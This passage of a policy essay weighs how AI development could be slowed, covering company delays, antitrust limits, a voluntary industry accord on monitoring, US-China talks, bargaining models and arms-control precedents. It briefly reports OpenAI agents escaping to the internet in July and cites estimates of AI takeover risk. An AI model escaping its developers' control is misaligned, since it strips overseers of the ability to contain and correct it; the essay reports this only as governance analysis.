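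A company could also get round the rule by training many models that are each slightly too weak to count as an advance, or by calling a project safety research when it also makes models more capable. Evaluators inside the company might notice either trick, which is one reason to take the plan's first step before the others.

### Antitrust law, investors and self-interest

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output. A joint promise to develop AI more slowly looks a lot like such an agreement, even if its purpose is safety. In September a class action accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating a slowdown at the possible expense of their paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit came nine days after Amodei's essay, when there was little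 evidence of a slowdown.

Some reply that no company needs permission to slow itself down. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, has also said that firms may slow down without a waiver. In October, Hanley and Rao (2026) went further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

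The law doesn't stop a company from delaying its own model, hiring evaluators or publishing its safety methods. But in a stag hunt, whether a company holds back depends on whether the others do too. The natural way to coordinate is to promise "we will if you will", which competitors have to be careful about. Companies could instead each announce a limit and see whether others match it, since courts don't usually treat parallel behaviour as illegal unless there is an agreement behind it. This is slower than a contract, and less reliable because any company can drop its limit without breaking a promise.

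A law that set the pace for all frontier developers would remove the problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation has largely stalled in Congress, but Democrats will take control of both chambers in January and their leaders want a bill. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto it.

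Investors are another source of pressure. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI postponed its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also want a return.

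Investors at first reacted surprisingly well to a delay. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% to $106.45 on the day that Amodei announced a delay to its next model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The week before, they had fallen below their offer price of $83. One day's trading is weak evidence, and a delay of a few weeks only postpones revenue, but a slowdown lasting years would reduce what the chips and data centres already under construction can earn. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, so a long slowdown could hurt many people who have never directly bought shares in an AI company.

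The sceptics' other charge is that the leader wants to freeze the race while it is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he notes that Anthropic is winning the race, has had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote. He concludes that the industry should not be allowed to regulate itself. The leader's self-interest may affect whether it has the right to set the pace, but it gives little reason to doubt that a slow pace would last, because a slowdown is more stable if the leader profits from it. The followers are the problem, because they have less reason to accept a rule that keeps them behind.

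A company shows its intentions more clearly by what it gives up without waiting for its rivals than by what it publishes. Using outside evaluators takes Anthropic little time, and a 14-day wait probably sets it back a few days. Delaying the training of its next model is a larger sacrifice.

### What the companies did after September

Six companies made a joint commitment at the White House on 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

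The accord asks for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Companies should monitor what their models can do and how they behave, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

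All six could sign the accord because it left out the question that divided them. Huang had disagreed with Amodei's call to slow down, but he could accept audits that didn't require his customers to buy fewer chips. A weak agreement that everyone signs does not by itself slow AI development, but it may still help by creating the auditors that a stronger one would need.

Meanwhile, companies kept releasing new models. METR published its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. In late October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Fable took first place. OpenAI, which had delayed Astra in September, released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

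None of these releases broke Amodei's plan, which allows companies to go on training models. But there was no measurable slowing either. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before describes October, a month after its chief executive had called for restraint. It came too early to test the measures that Anthropic announced on 30 November, which are the most concrete so far:

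| Anthropic's measure | What it slows | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next frontier model starts in January instead of November | The first stage of training | Other research, and the use of existing models |
| A 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier | Use of that model to make AI more capable | Safety research, and all research with older models |
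| More than 100 technical staff move to alignment, security and safeguards | The teams that make models more capable | Those teams' remaining work |
| No general release of new frontier models until the filters against misuse improve | Public access | Use inside the company |

Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic wants the time to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment. Anthropic says that no particular incident caused the delay and that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The delay applies to pretraining, not to all of Anthropic's research (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026), so the company could still use its chips and researchers to improve its existing models in the meantime.

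ABC News quotes Amodei calling the six weeks "substantial" in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At twice the old pace, companies would make about three months' worth of progress in six weeks. But in September Amodei argued for an extra year or two, and six weeks is less than an eighth of a year. Parekh reports that Amodei calls the voluntary measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could end them without breaking a promise.

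The pause in releases is the measure least likely to slow a takeoff. An intelligence explosion depends on what developers do with models internally, and a company can keep its best model from the public while using it to build the next one. Government restrictions in the summer had the same limitation. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks because of export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan. Still, these episodes show that the US government can restrict American companies without their consent.

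In early December the government reportedly tried a request instead. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December they announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

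This request to stop research in one narrow field went to two companies that were already cooperating, and it led to tighter secrecy instead of a public commitment to stop. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing such research because nobody can assume that the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Her argument applies premise 3 of the objection to codes. The premise is stronger here than for AI in general, because anyone can find a mathematical weakness, while a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips.

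### How long can a leader afford to wait?

A company or country that is ahead can give up some of its lead in exchange for time to work on safety. If it stops completely, it can wait until its closest rival draws level. If it only slows down, it can keep going for longer before the rival catches up. Suppose that the leader has a lead of L months, cuts its speed to a fraction f of the rival's, and the rival carries on as before. The rival draws level after:

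L / (1 − f) months

| Lead | Full stop | Half speed | Three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

A leader can delay only by the length of its lead, however gently it slows down. With a six-month lead, it can run at half speed for a year and make six months of progress, or at three-quarters speed for two years and make 18 months of progress. Either way, it ends up six months behind where it would have been. It can choose when to use that time, and the best moment is probably just before AI reaches a dangerous level, when there is most to learn from the models and least room for mistakes.

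A single company has little room to slow down on its own. Amodei puts the gap between American companies at no more than a few months in most cases, and first place on one leading ranking changed hands twice within a few weeks this autumn. A leading company can delay for six weeks, as Anthropic did, once or perhaps twice before it loses its lead. Another company then has the models that most need careful handling.

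Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which other companies follow a leader's good example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This may well explain how safety tests and outside evaluators spread. A slower pace is harder to spread this way, because a rival that also slows down gives up what it is competing for. In Gan's model, when one company slows down, its rivals do too, but by less. Amodei also concedes that the approach works better for the leading company, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

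If all the American developers slowed down together, their lead over China would limit how long they could delay. Amodei estimates that lead at six to 12 months at most in nearly all cases, and Epoch AI's average is seven months. A coalition could therefore delay perhaps two or three times as long as a single company, without needing anything from China. At best, though, that would only reach the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei wants, and it would use up the entire lead.

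Export controls are meant to make the democracies' lead last longer. If China has fewer chips, its developers should progress more slowly, and the democracies can slow down without losing as much ground. Suppose the controls hold Chinese developers to three quarters of America's full speed. With a six-month lead, the democracies could then run at half speed for two years instead of one, and gain a full year for safety research. They could run at three-quarters speed indefinitely without their lead shrinking. Amodei therefore wants to keep export controls in place while negotiating with China, rather than trade them away early.

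It isn't clear that the controls have this much effect. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the best Chinese models have stayed close behind, helped by smuggled chips and methods copied from the leaders. If American companies slowed down, there would be fewer new methods and models to copy, so Chinese companies might slow down too. But they could also use the time to improve their own chips and research, and a coalition wouldn't know which was happening until its lead had begun to shrink.

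Tighter chip controls would also make the last step of Amodei's plan harder. China would have to accept a speed limit that kept it in second place, from a rival that was restricting its access to chips to keep it there.

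## Could rival governments agree, and what do past treaties suggest?

The United States and China would both suffer if AI escaped human control, so they share an interest in a slower pace. They may still fail to agree on one, because any deal also affects which of them ends up more powerful. Political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in war and arms control.

### Why states that share a danger may not reach a deal

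In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever fight. War destroys lives and wealth, so some settlement should always leave both sides better off than a war would. The same reasoning applies to a race for superintelligence.

Let the benefits of advanced AI, including the power it brings, be worth 1 in total. If the two countries race, America wins everything with probability p, and China wins everything with probability 1 − p. Racing also costs America a and China b, mainly because it might end in disaster. Racing is then worth p − a to America and 1 − p − b to China. Both prefer a deal if it gives America a share that satisfies:

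p − a < America's share < p + b

If p is 75% and each side loses 15% of the benefits by racing, both countries are better off with any deal that gives America between 60% and 90% of the benefits. The more the two governments fear a disaster, the wider this range becomes.

Rival governments can miss the range of deals that both would prefer to racing if they disagree about who would win. Suppose Washington gives itself an 80% chance and Beijing gives China a 40% chance. Together they expect 120% of the benefits, so no division can satisfy both unless racing would cause them combined losses worth at least 20% of the benefits. They could compare evidence, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength and hide its methods. Talks can reduce this problem a little. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former officials' view that AI safety talks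 would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That prospect might make Beijing reluctant to take part.

Even governments that agree about the present may not trust each other's future promises. Suppose again that America would win a race today with a probability of 75%, but that during a slowdown China would catch up until America's chance was only 40%. By racing now, America gets 60% on average (75% minus the cost of 15%). If it waits, China can later threaten to race unless it gets a better deal, and America can then keep at most 55% (40% plus China's cost of 15%). China might promise today never to make that threat, but no court could hold it to the promise. America therefore races, although both countries would prefer a permanent deal at today's terms. In general, this happens when:

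fall in America's chance of winning > a + b

Here the fall is 35 points and the combined loss from racing is 30. If each side expected to lose 25% of the benefits by racing, the combined loss would be 50 and a deal would be possible again.

This version of the model counts only the final division. When countries also benefit along the way, a rising country can compensate a declining one during the transition if power doesn't shift too quickly. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power make bargaining break down. An intelligence explosion would shift power extremely quickly, so a slow takeoff would make later bargains easier to reach, though the first would still be difficult.

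Governments may also care about their gains compared with a rival's. Joseph Grieco put this into a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988):

value of a deal = own gain − k × (rival's gain − own gain)

The number k measures how much a state worries about falling behind. Both states want the deal only if neither gains more than (1 + k)/k times as much as the other. One side can gain up to twice as much as the other when k is 1, but only 1.25 times as much when k is 4. If both gain equally, the last term disappears, and even a very suspicious state should accept. Avoiding extinction would benefit two countries about as equally as anything could, while sharing algorithms with a rival that is behind would benefit them much less equally.

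The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed over this kind of problem. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international authority. America would give up its bombs only after the authority and its inspectors were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, since it would otherwise have to open its territory and stop its own project while America kept a monopoly. The two governments never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

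### A deal that both capitals could accept

Friedman similarly argues that Plan A confuses a shared interest with a bargain that both sides have reason to keep. The plan gives China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and eventually a position near the frontier. These are the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Friedman adds that verification can't help if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable.

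Plan A argues that China would accept a deal because it might do badly without one. China has far fewer chips, so it is not an actor "in whom power would concentrate by default" (quoted by Friedman). A country that expects to lose a race should settle for a modest share, and Plan A offers China a good one. Plan A suggests that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't yet appreciate how much superintelligence matters, and that it will change its position when the stakes become evident.

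Friedman replies that Chinese leaders could understand the danger and still refuse. They might prefer weaker AI that they fully control to stronger AI from a consortium whose inspectors can examine sensitive research. He thinks the Party sees technological self-reliance as essential to its own security. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, provides some recent evidence for this. The United States allows China to buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there had been few orders because China was trying to build up its own chip industry. A government that forgoes faster chips to become independent is putting independence ahead of speed, so it might accept a slower pace more readily than foreign inspectors.

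America could be just as hard to win over. Friedman points out that an alarmed president couldn't impose Plan A by order alone. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, and the owners could challenge the plan in court. He argues that Plan A gives each country the other's strengths, with America suddenly directing its industry as China does and China becoming as open to auditors as America.

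Still, Fearon's model suggests that Friedman's objection depends on how much leaders fear a race. In Plan A's story, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%, which gives America about 64% of their combined total, a rough measure of its share of the benefits. Suppose an American president thought that racing would bring a 75% chance of victory but do America harm equal to 15% of the total benefits. That president would just about accept the split (75 − 15 = 60). One who put the harm at 5% would refuse it (75 − 5 = 70). A serious accident might change the second president's mind by raising that estimate of the harm, but verification wouldn't.

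Friedman would treat Plan A as a distant possibility and begin with much smaller agreements, such as crisis hotlines, joint tests for catastrophic abilities, human control over nuclear decisions, and relief from export controls in return for compliance. Starting small lets each side see whether the other keeps its word before much depends on it. But this takes time, and if the AI Futures Project's current forecasts are right, governments have only a year or two before AI can do the work of the best human researchers.

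### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI repeatedly in 2026 but have agreed on nothing that would slow it down. At their Beijing summit in May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping arranged new talks on AI safety. Officials held the first talks in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

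Trump had already rejected the companies' calls for a slower pace. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters that month (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Just before Xi's visit to Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi sounded more cautious at the summit, saying both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

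On 26 September, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which give the dialogue different names. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House also promised another exchange "by November", while the State Council promised one in November.

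Nobody outside the two governments seems to know how the incident channel is meant to work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July would be a natural test case for deciding whether, and how soon, Washington should have warned Beijing that the agents had reached the internet.

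The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a speech beforehand, Bessent said that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks but doesn't mention a session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether a separate one took place in November. The dialogue is known to have met once, in September, and perhaps a second time if the leaders' own conversation counts.

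Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong AI regulation and wouldn't allow it. Three days earlier, his administration had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

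The most definite result concerned weapons. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action, and that AI should not be able to launch one autonomously. This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the new agreement includes no inspections, and a military could comply with it while developing AI as fast as it liked. Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories should keep their lead.

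China's public position is friendlier to international rules than America's. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. According to Friedman, official Chinese policy supports AI safety while strongly insisting on sovereignty and the right to develop. Xi's phrase about human control is compatible with very fast progress, and neither he nor Trump has offered to limit it.

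Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value each places on AI in global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult. If the two countries are in a stag hunt, talks alone can build the confidence each needs before it holds back, but in a prisoner's dilemma each would promise restraint and then race. In either case, the alert channel could serve the more modest purpose of keeping one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

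The relationship also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, before Plan A's six-month pause in training would be over. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami.

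### Calls at the UN and the Manchester Compact

Many other governments want firmer rules. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) responds to a week of speeches and meetings at the United Nations in September. On the Monday, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 governments in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On the Wednesday, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

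The 22 countries that joined the declaration are about 11% of the UN's 193 members. Even if all the others joined, the declaration wouldn't slow anything as long as the United States kept racing. But a binding deal between the United States and China could slow most frontier development without a UN vote. The Security Council couldn't impose such a deal on either country, because each can veto its decisions.

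Smaller countries have some power over companies, though. Aguirre wants every country to license AI developers, hold them liable for serious harm, and exclude from its market those that can't meet basic safety requirements. A company would probably ignore a small country that did this alone. If the whole European Union did it, the lost revenue would matter more, although a developer could still use its best models internally to build the next ones.

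Britain hopes to bring the two powers into a broader agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

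The G20 is a better forum for this than most because it includes the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and South Korea, which are nearly all the governments that matter for chips. But it works by consensus and cannot enforce its decisions. Trump could block the compact, or he could accept it because it asks for little, as he did with the companies' voluntary accord in September. As described so far, the compact does not limit the pace of AI. Its independent checks could still be useful later, because a limit on pace would need inspectors.

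### How past agreements have fared

One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. Those treaties are the usual comparison, but countries have also restrained other dangerous technologies, with very different results.

| Agreement | Dates | Who took part | Main breach or breakdown |
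|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Signed 1987, in force since 1989 | Every UN member | Illegal production of CFC-11 in eastern China in the 2010s |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Signed 1968, in force since 1970 | About 190 states, but never India, Israel or Pakistan | Secret programmes in Iraq and Libya; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Signed 1972, in force since 1975 | Nearly 190 states | A huge Soviet weapons programme that continued until about 1992 |
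| START | Signed 1991, in force 1994–2009 | The US and the Soviet Union, then Russia and three other successor states | None that ended it; it expired |
| New START | Signed 2010, in force 2011–2026 | The US and Russia | Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2015 | Iran, six other countries and the European Union | The US left in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 |
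| Restraint on human germline editing | National laws and scientific norms, with no worldwide treaty | Most countries with relevant rules | He Jiankui's gene-edited babies, announced in 2018 |

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer by phasing out chemicals such as CFCs, once used in refrigerators and spray cans. It has eliminated nearly 99% of the chemicals it originally targeted. Every country in the UN now belongs to it, but it began with about two dozen signatories in 1987. To take effect, it needed ratification by 11 parties that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals.

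The founders then gave other countries reasons to join. Members stopped trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out lost its suppliers. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid their additional costs. Membership became universal in 2009, 20 years after the treaty took effect. The founders didn't need near-universal agreement to begin, and the treaty later produced it. Plan A would recruit smaller countries in much the same way, by giving members access to AI and allowing non-members few chips.

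Members can also tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that binds even those who voted against it, although they usually try to reach consensus. So governments have sometimes accepted the risk of being outvoted. Plan A's two powers might refuse to, because governments had much less to lose over refrigerants than these two would over AI.

The payoffs were also far more favourable than they are for AI. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, was developing substitutes and came to support international limits before the signing. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost America about $21 billion, and that the benefits, mainly from preventing skin cancer, would exceed $1 trillion even if America cut its CFC use alone. In Grace's game, this makes holding back the best choice whatever others do. No country could hope to dominate the world by making more CFCs,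 and people could keep using refrigerators without them.

The Montreal Protocol survived serious cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for about five years, although the treaty banned its production. Scientists later used measurements from Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after a crackdown there. The ozone layer could tolerate that delay, but an AI agreement with a breakout time of a year or two could not. There is also no equivalent of air sampling that would let a neighboring country detect a secret training run.

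### Gene-edited babies

Scientists have mostly refrained from human germline editing, which means changing an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations can inherit. No worldwide treaty prohibits it. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Five of the 75 allowed exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted the practice.

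One scientist, He Jiankui, broke this restraint. In November 2018, he announced in China that he had edited the genes of twin girls to try to protect them from HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, since many laboratories had the tools and one went ahead. Yet the restraint largely continued, because other scientists gained nothing by hurrying to follow him. His experiment didn't give China any power over its neighbours.

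Germline editing shows that people can hold back from a technology without inspectors or identical values. It also shows why restraint is easier when going first brings little money or power. That restraint may be weakening, though. In 2025 Preventive, an American start-up, announced it had raised about $30 million to research whether embryo editing could be safe. AI, by contrast, already earns its developers billions, and one developer's success could force every competitor to change its plans.

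### Nuclear weapons for some countries and not others

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is close to universal but very unequal. Five countries could keep their nuclear weapons, while the others promised not to acquire any. In return, the others got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would work towards disarmament. In 1963, President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today.

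Several things helped besides the treaty's text. Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading, and they pressured their allies. Many of those allies had American or Soviet protection, so they had less need for weapons of their own. Inspectors checked civilian reactors, and suppliers restricted exports of the most sensitive equipment. China and France, two of the five permitted nuclear powers, joined only in 1992, so the treaty worked for more than 20 years without them.

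The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an encouraging precedent for a slowdown led by two powers that control the chips. Enriched uranium and advanced chips are both hard to make, and a few countries supply the equipment for each. The treaty also lasted even though some countries refused to join. Pakistan built a bomb partly because India had one, but Germany and Japan didn't follow. A new nuclear power can threaten its neighbours, but it can't disarm the United States. If the first country with superintelligence could do that, a single holdout from an AI agreement would matter far more.

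The treaty is not a precedent for restraint by the leading powers. The American and Soviet governments persuaded other countries to forgo nuclear weapons but kept building their own. The world's stock of warheads kept growing for 16 years after the treaty took effect and peaked at about 70,000 in 1986.

### The biological weapons programme that inspectors never saw

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons and has almost as many members as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it and signed in 1972. Within about two years, Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that developed anthrax, smallpox and plague as weapons under the cover of civilian research. Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme.

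Western governments had warnings that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The scale of the Soviet weapons programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Attempts to add inspections to the convention failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

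This history suggests that whistleblowers are less reliable than they would be if each insider had a 1% chance of talking in a given year. The Soviet programme was large but kept its main secrets for about 15 years, so each person's chance of talking must have been tiny. The Soviet government controlled its scientists' travel and could punish their families, and an authoritarian government running a secret AI project might do the same.

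An AI agreement should be easier to verify than the Biological Weapons Convention where it covers large data centres, because satellites can find them and inspectors can count their chips. A large data centre needs as much power as a small city, while a biological weapons factory does not, and it looks much like a vaccine factory. Research on algorithms is closer to the Soviet case, because it needs little visible equipment and a safety laboratory could do forbidden work under cover of permitted work. Almost every country had agreed to the convention, including the Soviet Union, which broke it on the largest scale.

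### Two members and many inspections

START and New START covered few countries. New START had only two members, the United States and Russia, out of nine nuclear powers, but they owned roughly 90% of the world's nuclear warheads. START limited each side to 6,000 warheads by the treaty's own counting rules, and New START limited each to 1,550 warheads deployed on long-range missiles and bombers. Under New START, each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and the two carried out 328 inspections in total before inspections stopped.

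These treaties worked for almost 30 years, with a gap between them, largely because neither country could have gained much by cheating. Both had enough missiles on submarines and in silos to retaliate after any attack. A hundred hidden warheads wouldn't have changed that, and inspectors would have had time to notice if either country was hiding a thousand. The two arsenals were also about the same size, so equal limits didn't lock in a lead for either side.

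Neither condition clearly holds for AI. The United States has several times as much compute as China, and a hidden project that automates research could turn a small advantage into a large one. A long breakout time would make AI more like the nuclear case, which is one reason to limit chips and methods as well as finished models.

Poor political relations ended New START before any technical failure could. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after its full invasion of Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Trump wants a new one that includes China, but China has little reason to accept limits. It has just over 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

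This is the best available evidence for Friedman's point about a frozen lead. The dangers of nuclear weapons have been obvious since 1945 and verification is well developed, yet the country that is behind still refuses to accept a freeze that would keep it behind. The three leaders did meet in Shenzhen on the same day that Trump and Xi discussed AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. China would find an offer that let it catch up in AI much more attractive than an equal freeze, but the US Senate would be correspondingly harder to persuade.

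### A deal that ended with an election

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 resembles a slowdown more closely than the other precedents, because its explicit aim was to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb. Iran agreed to give up most of its enriched uranium and run far fewer centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. This raised the breakout time from two or three months to about a year. In return, the other countries lifted many of their economic sanctions.

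International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. In May 2018, Trump withdrew the United States from the deal anyway and restored its sanctions. He objected that some limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and regional allies. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. In 2025, Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and a wider war followed in 2026.

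The deal had seven parties, and the withdrawal of one was enough to bring it down. The other six wanted to continue, but European companies couldn't risk losing access to American banks and customers, so Iran lost the trade it had been promised. If a deal over AI depended on two governments, either could end it in the same way. This could happen even if inspectors reported that both were complying, because a new president might not value the agreement.

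President Obama never submitted the Iran deal to the Senate as a treaty, which would have needed the support of two thirds of the senators voting. That made it easier for President Trump to leave. A formal treaty offers somewhat more protection, but presidents have also left treaties that the Senate approved. President Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. The Montreal Protocol has lasted longer partly because chemical companies built new factories for the substitutes and then had little reason to lobby for the old products. AI developers under a slowdown would still have a reason to want it to end, because a more capable model would be worth a great deal to whoever could sell it first.

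## Can people who disagree about AI agree on its pace?

Premise 5 of the objection is that people disagree too deeply about AI to settle on a common pace. Whether that is true depends on what they disagree about. Some disputes are about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is and how soon superintelligence could arrive. Others are about values, above all how to weigh the lives that faster progress might save against a risk to everyone. People also disagree about power, because a delay would help some and hurt others, and about procedure, meaning who has the right to decide. New evidence can settle a dispute about facts, but someone could accept the evidence and still think that Trump and Xi have no right to set the pace for the rest of the world.

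### How dangerous, and how soon?

AI researchers disagree widely about the danger. In a 2023 survey led by Grace, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). When the organisers of a Harvard event asked their audience a similar question, the median was around 50%, probably because worried people are more likely to attend such events.

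*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that individual estimates range from nearly zero to computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%. It adds that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others to mean a permanent loss of control, so part of the disagreement is about words. The 2023 survey is also old for this field. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, November 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, had warned of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months.

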